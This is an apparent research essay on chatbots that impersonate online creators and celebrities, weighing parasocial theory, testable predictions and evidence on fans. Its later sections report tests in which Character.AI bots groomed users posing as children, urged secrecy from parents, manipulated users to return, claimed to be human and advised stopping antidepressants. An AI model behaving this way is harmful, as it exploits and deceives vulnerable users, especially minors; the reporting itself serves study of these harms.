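In discussing influencers, Hartmann says an online follower is in a parasocial interaction if they wrongly feel that an exchange is mutual, personally directed or equally intimate. A fan who believes the bot remembered his tent is right, but if he also feels that Marsh has been thinking about him, he is under the illusion Hartmann describes. So "parasocial" fits the fan's tie to the creator well, even on the strict definition, while "human–computer interaction" seems to describe his tie to the bot better.

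In the older case of bonds with fictional characters, a viewer can love the character and be indifferent to the actor. Persona bots make that separation harder, because the "character" has the creator's name and supposedly her opinions. A researcher would therefore have to ask fans about the bot and the creator separately, since a single question about how close they feel to "Marsh" would mix up the two.

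### Five predictions

Research on human media figures suggests five effects that persona bots might have. Each is specific enough to test and could turn out to be wrong.

#### Existing attachment transfers to the bot

A fan's parasocial relationship with a creator continues between exposures, so the fan starts the first chat with years of affection and a detailed idea of the creator. A bot with the creator's name and voice should evoke those feelings and seem familiar immediately.

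To test this, researchers could measure fans' closeness to Marsh, then give them one of two bots that send identical replies, one named Tilda Marsh and the other Alex. If attachment transfers, the fans closest to Marsh should warm to her bot more than others do, and this difference should be smaller or absent with Alex. The comparison matters because some people warm to any chatbot, and because Hwang and colleagues found that users of AI companions can carry impressions from one bot to another. The prediction fails if closeness to Marsh makes no difference, or makes the same difference for both bots. It would fail by a wider margin if devoted fans disliked her bot most because they noticed everything it got wrong.

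#### Trust in the creator makes the bot more persuasive

People use a creator's reputation to decide whether her advice is worth taking, and parasocial bonds with human figures are linked to persuasion in marketing, health and politics. If fans assume that the bot speaks for the creator, her reputation should make its advice somewhat more persuasive.

Tukachinsky and Sangalang (2016), however, report contrary evidence in *The Effect of Relational and Interactive Aspects of Parasocial Experiences*. They varied the audience's bond with a media figure and the sense of interacting with that figure, and neither had a significant effect on attitudes. A stronger sense of interaction made people resist the message more, especially when they had little prior bond with the figure. A chatbot imitating someone the user barely knows might therefore be less convincing than a plain article.

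In a fair test, both bots would recommend the same tent, and researchers would count how many people chose it. If the prediction is right, the Marsh name will make more difference to people who already trusted her. The prediction would be wrong if those people discounted the advice because software wrote it. Even if it is right, whether the effect is good for fans depends on how faithfully the bot represents Marsh, since the same trust would help sell a tent she would have told them not to buy.

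#### Personal replies deepen the bond

Wulf and colleagues' experiment lends some support to this prediction, as does the idea that people grow close through mutual disclosure. But a reply from a human streamer is flattering partly because it is rare and shows that he noticed one viewer among thousands. Marsh's bot answers everyone, so a personal reply may lose much of its value once fans realise this.

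Personal replies may also make fans feel closer to the bot but not to Marsh. Suppose that for two months half of a group of fans get replies that use what they have told the bot, while the other half get the same advice in general terms. If the first group feel no closer than the second to either the bot or Marsh, personal replies don't deepen the bond. If they feel closer only to the bot, the prediction holds for the bot but not for Marsh. If the difference disappears by the second month, that would suggest it came from novelty. The researchers would have to keep the number and length of the replies the same in both groups, because otherwise the first group might feel closer only because they had talked more.

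#### Withdrawing the bot causes grief

Viewers of *Friends* were upset to lose characters who had never spoken to them. When a bot shuts down, its fans also lose a confidant and a record of what they have said. But the creator is still alive and posting videos, which should soften the loss. Scott Galloway's bot lasted only six hours, so probably few people grieved for it.

Researchers could test the prediction that users grieve when a bot closes by surveying them before and after a planned closure and comparing them with fans who had only watched the creator's videos. It would be unethical to let people become attached to a bot and then remove it to measure their suffering. CarynAI's outage in October 2023 would have suited such a study if it had not come without warning. To confirm the prediction, researchers would need to find sadness and longing that last for some time and are worse in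 users who had felt closest to the bot, not just annoyance at losing a paid service. The prediction would be wrong if most users felt mildly irritated for a day, or if distress depended only on how much they had paid.

#### Out-of-character replies damage the bond with the creator

Fans can become disappointed in a media figure who behaves badly, and a bot that impersonates a creator behaves badly under the creator's name. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' argument about reputation suggests that the damage would be worst from a bot that is usually accurate, because people would no longer treat its mistakes as glitches.

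Fans may instead blame the company, particularly if they love the creator and want to excuse her. *Parasocial Forgiveness* (Osterman and Hecmanczuk, 2019) examines how people's forgiveness of celebrities relates to closeness, the severity of the offence and the sincerity of an apology. Sincerity is hard to apply here, because an apology generated by the bot is worth little and the creator may never learn that she has something to apologise for.

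An experiment could show fans a cruel reply from a bot, telling half of them that Marsh had approved the bot and half that she had not. If fans in both groups thought less of the bot but felt the same about Marsh, the prediction would be wrong. If they thought less of Marsh only when told she had approved the bot, that would suggest fans judge her for her decision and not merely for words with her name on them.

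This prediction applies only to replies that fans recognise as out of character. If Marsh's bot misrepresents her by flattering a fan and telling him to treat himself to the £350 tent, he has no way of knowing and may like her more for it.

### The case for harmless comfort

A more cheerful prediction is that most fans will enjoy the bot, take some comfort from it and carry on with their lives. Research on human figures offers decent support for this. Parasocial bonds are common and usually exist alongside ordinary friendships, and Li and colleagues found that they were more strongly associated with good outcomes than with bad ones. Many users may not be looking for a relationship. Kieserman and colleagues found that people on Character.AI mostly described wanting romantic role play and stories to take part in, which contradicts the usual picture of users seeking companionship.

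The prediction that bots comfort fans is compatible with most of the other five. Fans may find a bot soothing after a bad day because their affection for the creator has transferred to it. The two outlooks differ mainly on how many fans the bots harm and how badly. To test the optimistic outlook, researchers could give a random half of a creator's interested fans access to the bot for several months, then compare the two groups' well-being, sleep, spending and time with friends. That outlook would be wrong if the fans with access typically ended up lonelier or saw their friends less than the fans without it.

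Average well-being could rise even if a few fans were seriously harmed. Suppose that out of 1,000 fans, 970 gain a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale of well-being and 30 lose two points each. The average would still rise by 0.037 of a point. The 30 might include people who were already lonely or anxious, as the break-up studies suggest. Researchers would have to deliberately recruit enough people like these, because a typical sample of 200 fans would include only about six who were harmed.

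## What is known about effects on fans

Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing fans who were given a chatbot of a creator they follow with fans who weren't, so the evidence on the five predictions is indirect. It comes from fans of imitated voices and AI influencers, from users of companion chatbots in general, and from adults who posed as teenagers to see what celebrity bots would say.

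The closest study of real fans is *When AI Meets the K-pop culture*, in which Kang, Kim and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had used AI Private Call. The service plays fans voice messages in an AI imitation of their favourite idol's voice. The artificial voices and the way the service worked clashed with a fan culture that values what the idols themselves contribute. The study is rare in covering real fans of real performers, but they listened to messages and did not hold a conversation, and 15 interviews can't show how common a reaction is.

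Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. A columnist for The Star (2025) chatted with a Character.AI bot of the dancer Maddie Ziegler, who appeared on the reality show *Dance Moms* as a child. They planned a heist and recalled her time on the show, and the columnist got an email notification a day later. Any fan can tell that the heist is invented, but only a knowledgeable one could tell which of the memories were real.

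### The five predictions so far

#### Existing attachment transfers to the bot

The K-pop interviews are weak evidence against this prediction, because fans who were devoted to an idol still had reservations about an artificial version.

Hwang and colleagues found more favourable results among users of companion chatbots. They surveyed 303 American adults who used Replika or Character.AI, then had some of them chat once a week with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Its instructions were little more than to listen and keep its replies short. Of the 110 people who started, 84 completed the fourth week. Participants' ratings of their own companion strongly predicted their ratings of the plain bot, and the two sets of ratings became more alike from the third week.

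This suggests that feelings about one bot can carry over to another, though people who tend to give everything high ratings would produce some of the same pattern. The study did not test whether feelings for a human carry over to software.

People can become attached to an AI without first being attached to a real person it imitates. MediaCat UK's *Women bond with AI and human creators in the same way* describes an experiment in which women went through the stages of a parasocial relationship similarly with human and AI influencers. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025) found almost universal affection among fans of Neuro-sama, an AI streamer that doesn't copy a real person. The fans knew it was a program but chose to treat it as something like a friend or a daughter. So if Tilda Marsh's viewers grew fond of her bot, that alone would not show that their fondness came from their feelings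 for her.

#### Trust in the creator makes the bot more persuasive

No study seems to have measured whether a creator's name makes a bot's advice more persuasive. The Question Time experiment showed that people can find an imitation of a public figure more authentic than the real person's answers. That would help a bot use the person's authority, but the researchers did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind. The tests of celebrity bots on Character.AI, described below, show only what the bots said, because the users were adult researchers posing as teenagers, with no intention of following the advice.

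#### Personal replies deepen the bond

The best randomised evidence on chatbots and attachment comes from a four-week trial that Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI reported in 2025. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to open-ended conversations, personal topics or non-personal topics. People who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended conversations, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

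That result doesn't fit the simple view that confiding in a bot makes people depend on it. But the trial is only a partial test, because it varied what people talked about and not whether the bot used what it knew about them. ChatGPT also wasn't impersonating anyone the participants already liked.

Other evidence is more supportive but can't establish cause. For *'My Dataset of Love'*, Wang, Pang and Hui (2025) studied discussions of AI romance on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and interviewed 23 people, 12 of whom had experienced it. Users were very willing to confide in their AI partners, and the researchers described the relationships as reciprocal. In Hwang and colleagues' survey, people who engaged more with their companion reported more attachment and psychological dependence, even after controlling for how much they disclosed.

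Attached people presumably also talk more, so the influence could run either way. Hwang and colleagues' model assumes that a parasocial bond comes first and leads to more engagement. When they reversed those two steps, about half of the statistically significant links lost their significance. The data therefore fit the original order somewhat better, in which the bond comes before much of the talking that is supposed to deepen it.

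Personal replies from a bot might weaken a fan's bond with the creator. *Made with AI* (2025) combined engagement data from TikTok with six experiments on posts with an AI label. The label reduced engagement because it suggested that the creator had made less effort, which weakened viewers' one-sided bond with the creator. Doubts about the posts' quality did not explain the effect. A label that signalled more effort reduced the loss. If Marsh wrote and checked the bot's source material, telling viewers so might therefore help her keep more of their affection. But viewers may judge a conversation differently from a post, and some fans may never have expected Marsh to answer them in person.

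#### Withdrawing the bot causes grief

This prediction has the most support, although the evidence comes from companion apps, not bots of creators. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, covers several studies of Replika. In a Norwegian study, researchers interviewed 25 users over time. Updates and technical faults damaged their trust and made the companion seem like someone else, which led to grief and abandoned relationships. In a Spanish study of a Reddit forum with more than 70,000 members, researchers found that mass deletions had caused grief, pain and helplessness, and that some users felt they were "losing a lifeline".

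These studies show that some users grieve, but not what proportion do. A forum's total membership can't be treated as the sample size, and people who were only mildly annoyed had less reason to post.

At least one user in Wang and colleagues' study reacted differently to such changes. Six months into a relationship with an AI partner, she said that even when his model and manner of speech changed, "I can still feel his essence within." A fan might be less forgiving of a persona bot, because the fan can compare it with a real person.

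The Replika research also suggests that changing a bot can upset people even if it isn't shut down. Meta's transfer of its AI characters to newer models would be a good opportunity to test this.

#### Out-of-character replies damage the bond with the creator

There is even less evidence about effects on fans. Kieserman and colleagues analysed Reddit posts by Character.AI users and found no consensus about who was responsible for unwanted replies. The main candidates included the company, the person who had built the bot, and the user, but not a celebrity whose name was on the bot. This is only mildly reassuring for people whose fans make bots of them, because most bots on the site don't represent real people and the question may seldom have come up.

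An authorised bot seems riskier for a creator than an unauthorised one because the creator chose to offer it. The TikTok results suggest that creators can lose some goodwill by using AI even when the content isn't offensive. It isn't known whether they would lose much more if a bot gave a cruel or foolish reply.

### Loneliness and comfort

The largest recent survey of young people and AI companions, by Gallup with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

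This does not show that AI companions make people lonely, and Gallup warned that its findings could not settle the question. Suppose that companions have no effect on anyone, and that 200 out of 1,000 young people are lonely. Half of the lonely people use a companion, as do 230 of the other 800, so about a third of the group use one. The users are still twice as likely to be lonely as the non-users, at about 30% compared with 15%.

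A third factor could also explain some of the link. Gallup found that young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship, and that those who often talked online to such friends or to strangers tended to be lonelier. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that a Common Sense Media survey found an association between how children used chatbots and their mental health. The same caution applies, because a distressed child may use a chatbot differently from a happy one.

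The MIT and OpenAI trial offers stronger evidence about cause, but it doesn't answer this question either. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used it, so this finding is only a correlation. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the trial can compare kinds of chatbot use but can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

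The study randomly assigned participants to voice or text chatbots. Loneliness and dependence initially seemed lower with voice than with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. A familiar creator's voice might have quite different effects from a stranger's, so these results aren't evidence that a cloned voice is good for fans who use it lightly.

The evidence of benefit has similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. They were lonelier than typical students, yet many felt they had substantial social support, and 3% (about 30 people) said the app had helped relieve suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, and the students may have misjudged what helped them. But if even a few of them were right, the benefit was large, and critics who take users' reports of grief seriously should also take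 these reports seriously.

AI companionship seems to be neither very good nor very bad for most young people. In most of the countries Gallup surveyed, those who used AI as a companion were more likely to rate the relationship as medium quality than as high or low. But almost half of the Australians with AI friends called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, which suggests that AI has not replaced friends for most of them.

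These figures don't separate bots of real people from other companion bots. A fan may get a good deal of pleasure from joking with a bot of a favourite singer, but researchers have measured that pleasure even less than loneliness.

### Kinds of harm

Five kinds of harm matter most for fans:

- False belief: the fan comes to believe something untrue about who is speaking, or about what the creator thinks.
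- Financial harm: the fan spends more than they can afford, or pays for contact or approval that they aren't getting.
- Dependence: the fan finds it hard to stop, or the bot crowds out sleep, work or other people.
- Sexual exploitation: the bot draws a child into sexual or romantic conversation, or presses an unwilling adult into it.
- Bad advice: the fan acts on harmful advice, perhaps because they trust the person whose name is on it.

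The clearest case of false belief is that of Thongbue Wongbandue, who set out to meet the chatbot Big sis Billie, although it did not claim to be a particular celebrity. The best evidence of financial harm is Caryn Marjorie's statement that some fans of CarynAI had spent thousands of dollars within days, though she did not say whether they could afford it. Research on companion apps tells us little about actual spending. *Loneliness to consumption intention*, for example, studies what users intend to buy.

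Some Character.AI users describe themselves as addicted. Kieserman and colleagues gathered 830 Reddit posts on the subject, partly from a small forum devoted to it and partly by searching other forums for words such as "addict". The posts are good evidence that some people feel unable to stop, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because the researchers specifically looked for posts about addiction.

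The bad-advice cases come from testers. For Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), a tester asked chatbot characters about stopping antidepressants. The bots at first discouraged stopping abruptly, but two eventually supported tapering off under the chatbot's supervision and wrote personalised plans. This advice is dangerous whoever gives it. No documented case seems to show that a fan was harmed by following a creator bot's advice because it carried the creator's name. Such cases would be hard to find, though, because a harmed fan might never report where the advice came from.

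### Celebrity bots and accounts posing as teenagers

The most detailed evidence about sexual exploitation comes from *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a report by the family advocacy group ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative. Adult researchers set up Character.AI accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. The 12-year-old's account gave her age as 13, the site's minimum, but she told each bot that she was 12.

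The researchers chose ten bots to suit each child's interests, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to every bot for 15 minutes, revealing the child's age within the first five. They then held longer conversations, of 30 to 60 minutes, with the 26 bots that contributed ideas of their own and showed curiosity about the user. Over about 50 hours, they counted 669 harmful replies:

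| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

That is roughly one every four and a half minutes, but it isn't the rate an ordinary teenager would have encountered. The researchers dropped the less responsive bots after the first round and sometimes raised sensitive subjects to see what would happen. They also used broad categories, counting flirting and excessive praise as grooming and requests for more time together as emotional manipulation.

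In the worst examples, bots with adult personas role-played kissing and undressing users who had said they were children, and several told them to hide the relationship from their parents. The site's filters blocked some of the sexual messages but did not end the conversations. When the researchers took breaks, many bots sent messages urging them to come back. Even the adult researchers felt some compulsion to keep talking longer than they had planned.

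About 12 of the 50 bots were named after real people, including the singer Olivia Rodrigo, the podcaster Joe Rogan and the American football player Patrick Mahomes. ParentsTogether Action did not count these bots' harmful replies separately, so it is impossible to tell from the totals whether they gave harmful replies more often than the other bots.

The individual conversations do show how a bot can attribute statements to a celebrity who never made them. When Connor said that his father wanted a gun to shoot up the factory that had fired him, the Mahomes bot called this "definitely understandable" and later offered Connor cannabis gummies. The Rogan bot agreed with Connor that women inventing rape allegations for money was a "real problem". A bot of the singer Chappell Roan argued to a 14-year-old that a romantic relationship between them was acceptable.

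Nothing in the tests suggests that the real people had said or approved any of this. A teenage fan who believed the Mahomes bot would have been misled about Mahomes as well as badly advised. Some bots spoke in voices that ParentsTogether Action described as very accurate copies of celebrities' voices. Others insisted that they were human, and some of these invented evidence or cast doubt on adults who disagreed. One example is the Mahomes bot's response when Connor said his mother had told him it was AI.

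The tests are strong evidence of how the bots would behave toward a user who clearly appeared to be a child. They can't show how a real child would have reacted, because the children in them were invented.

### What Character.AI has changed for minors

Character.AI had announced protections for teenagers before these tests. In December 2024 it limited what teenagers could write to bots and what bots could write back. In March 2025 it added a weekly activity report for parents, but teenagers had to find the option and turn it on themselves.

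Futurism noted in its coverage of the tests that the company had also tried to keep minors away from bots of real people, hired safety staff and deleted many fandom characters. The fictional child users in the tests still reached a dozen bots named after real people. One was called "Elons Muskes", a spelling that may have got it past a restriction covering Elon Musk.

After the tests, the company announced its largest change, the October 2025 ban on under-18s chatting with characters. The ban removes the need to decide which bots are safe for teenagers, which was done badly under the earlier measures. On chatting, it also goes as far as ParentsTogether Action's main recommendation, to limit the site to verified adults.

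The ban works only if the site can identify users under 18. In August 2025 it did not verify ages, so a child could open an adult account by entering a false birth date. No one seems to have published a comparable test since the ban, so it is unclear how many minors still get past it. The ban also does not protect vulnerable adults.

### Harms that need a real person

One way to tell whether a harm depends on impersonating a real person is to imagine the same bot giving the same replies under an invented name. If Marsh's bot were called Alex, a fan could still become dependent on it, overspend on it or follow its dangerous advice. But he could not get a false idea of what Marsh thinks, or lose respect for her because of something the bot said.

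Chatbots can sexually exploit users or give them bad medical advice without impersonating a real person. Some of ParentsTogether Action's most disturbing conversations were with an invented art teacher and an invented stepsister. A bot of Rey, a *Star Wars* character, told a 13-year-old with depression to stop taking her antidepressants and explained how to hide this from her parents.

A real name could still make these harms worse. A teenager who already admires a singer might trust her bot sooner than an unknown teacher, and might find its attention more flattering. A fan might also pay more for a chat if he thinks some of the money buys Marsh's attention. These effects are plausible, but the evidence doesn't yet show whether they exist or how large they are.

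The distinction affects which remedies would work. Rules on consent and likeness can stop a company from using Roan's name and voice, but would leave the art teacher online. Age limits and strict rules against romantic chat with children would address both cases. They would not help an adult fan who wrongly believes that a podcaster recommended an investment, because that harm comes from the use of the podcaster's name.
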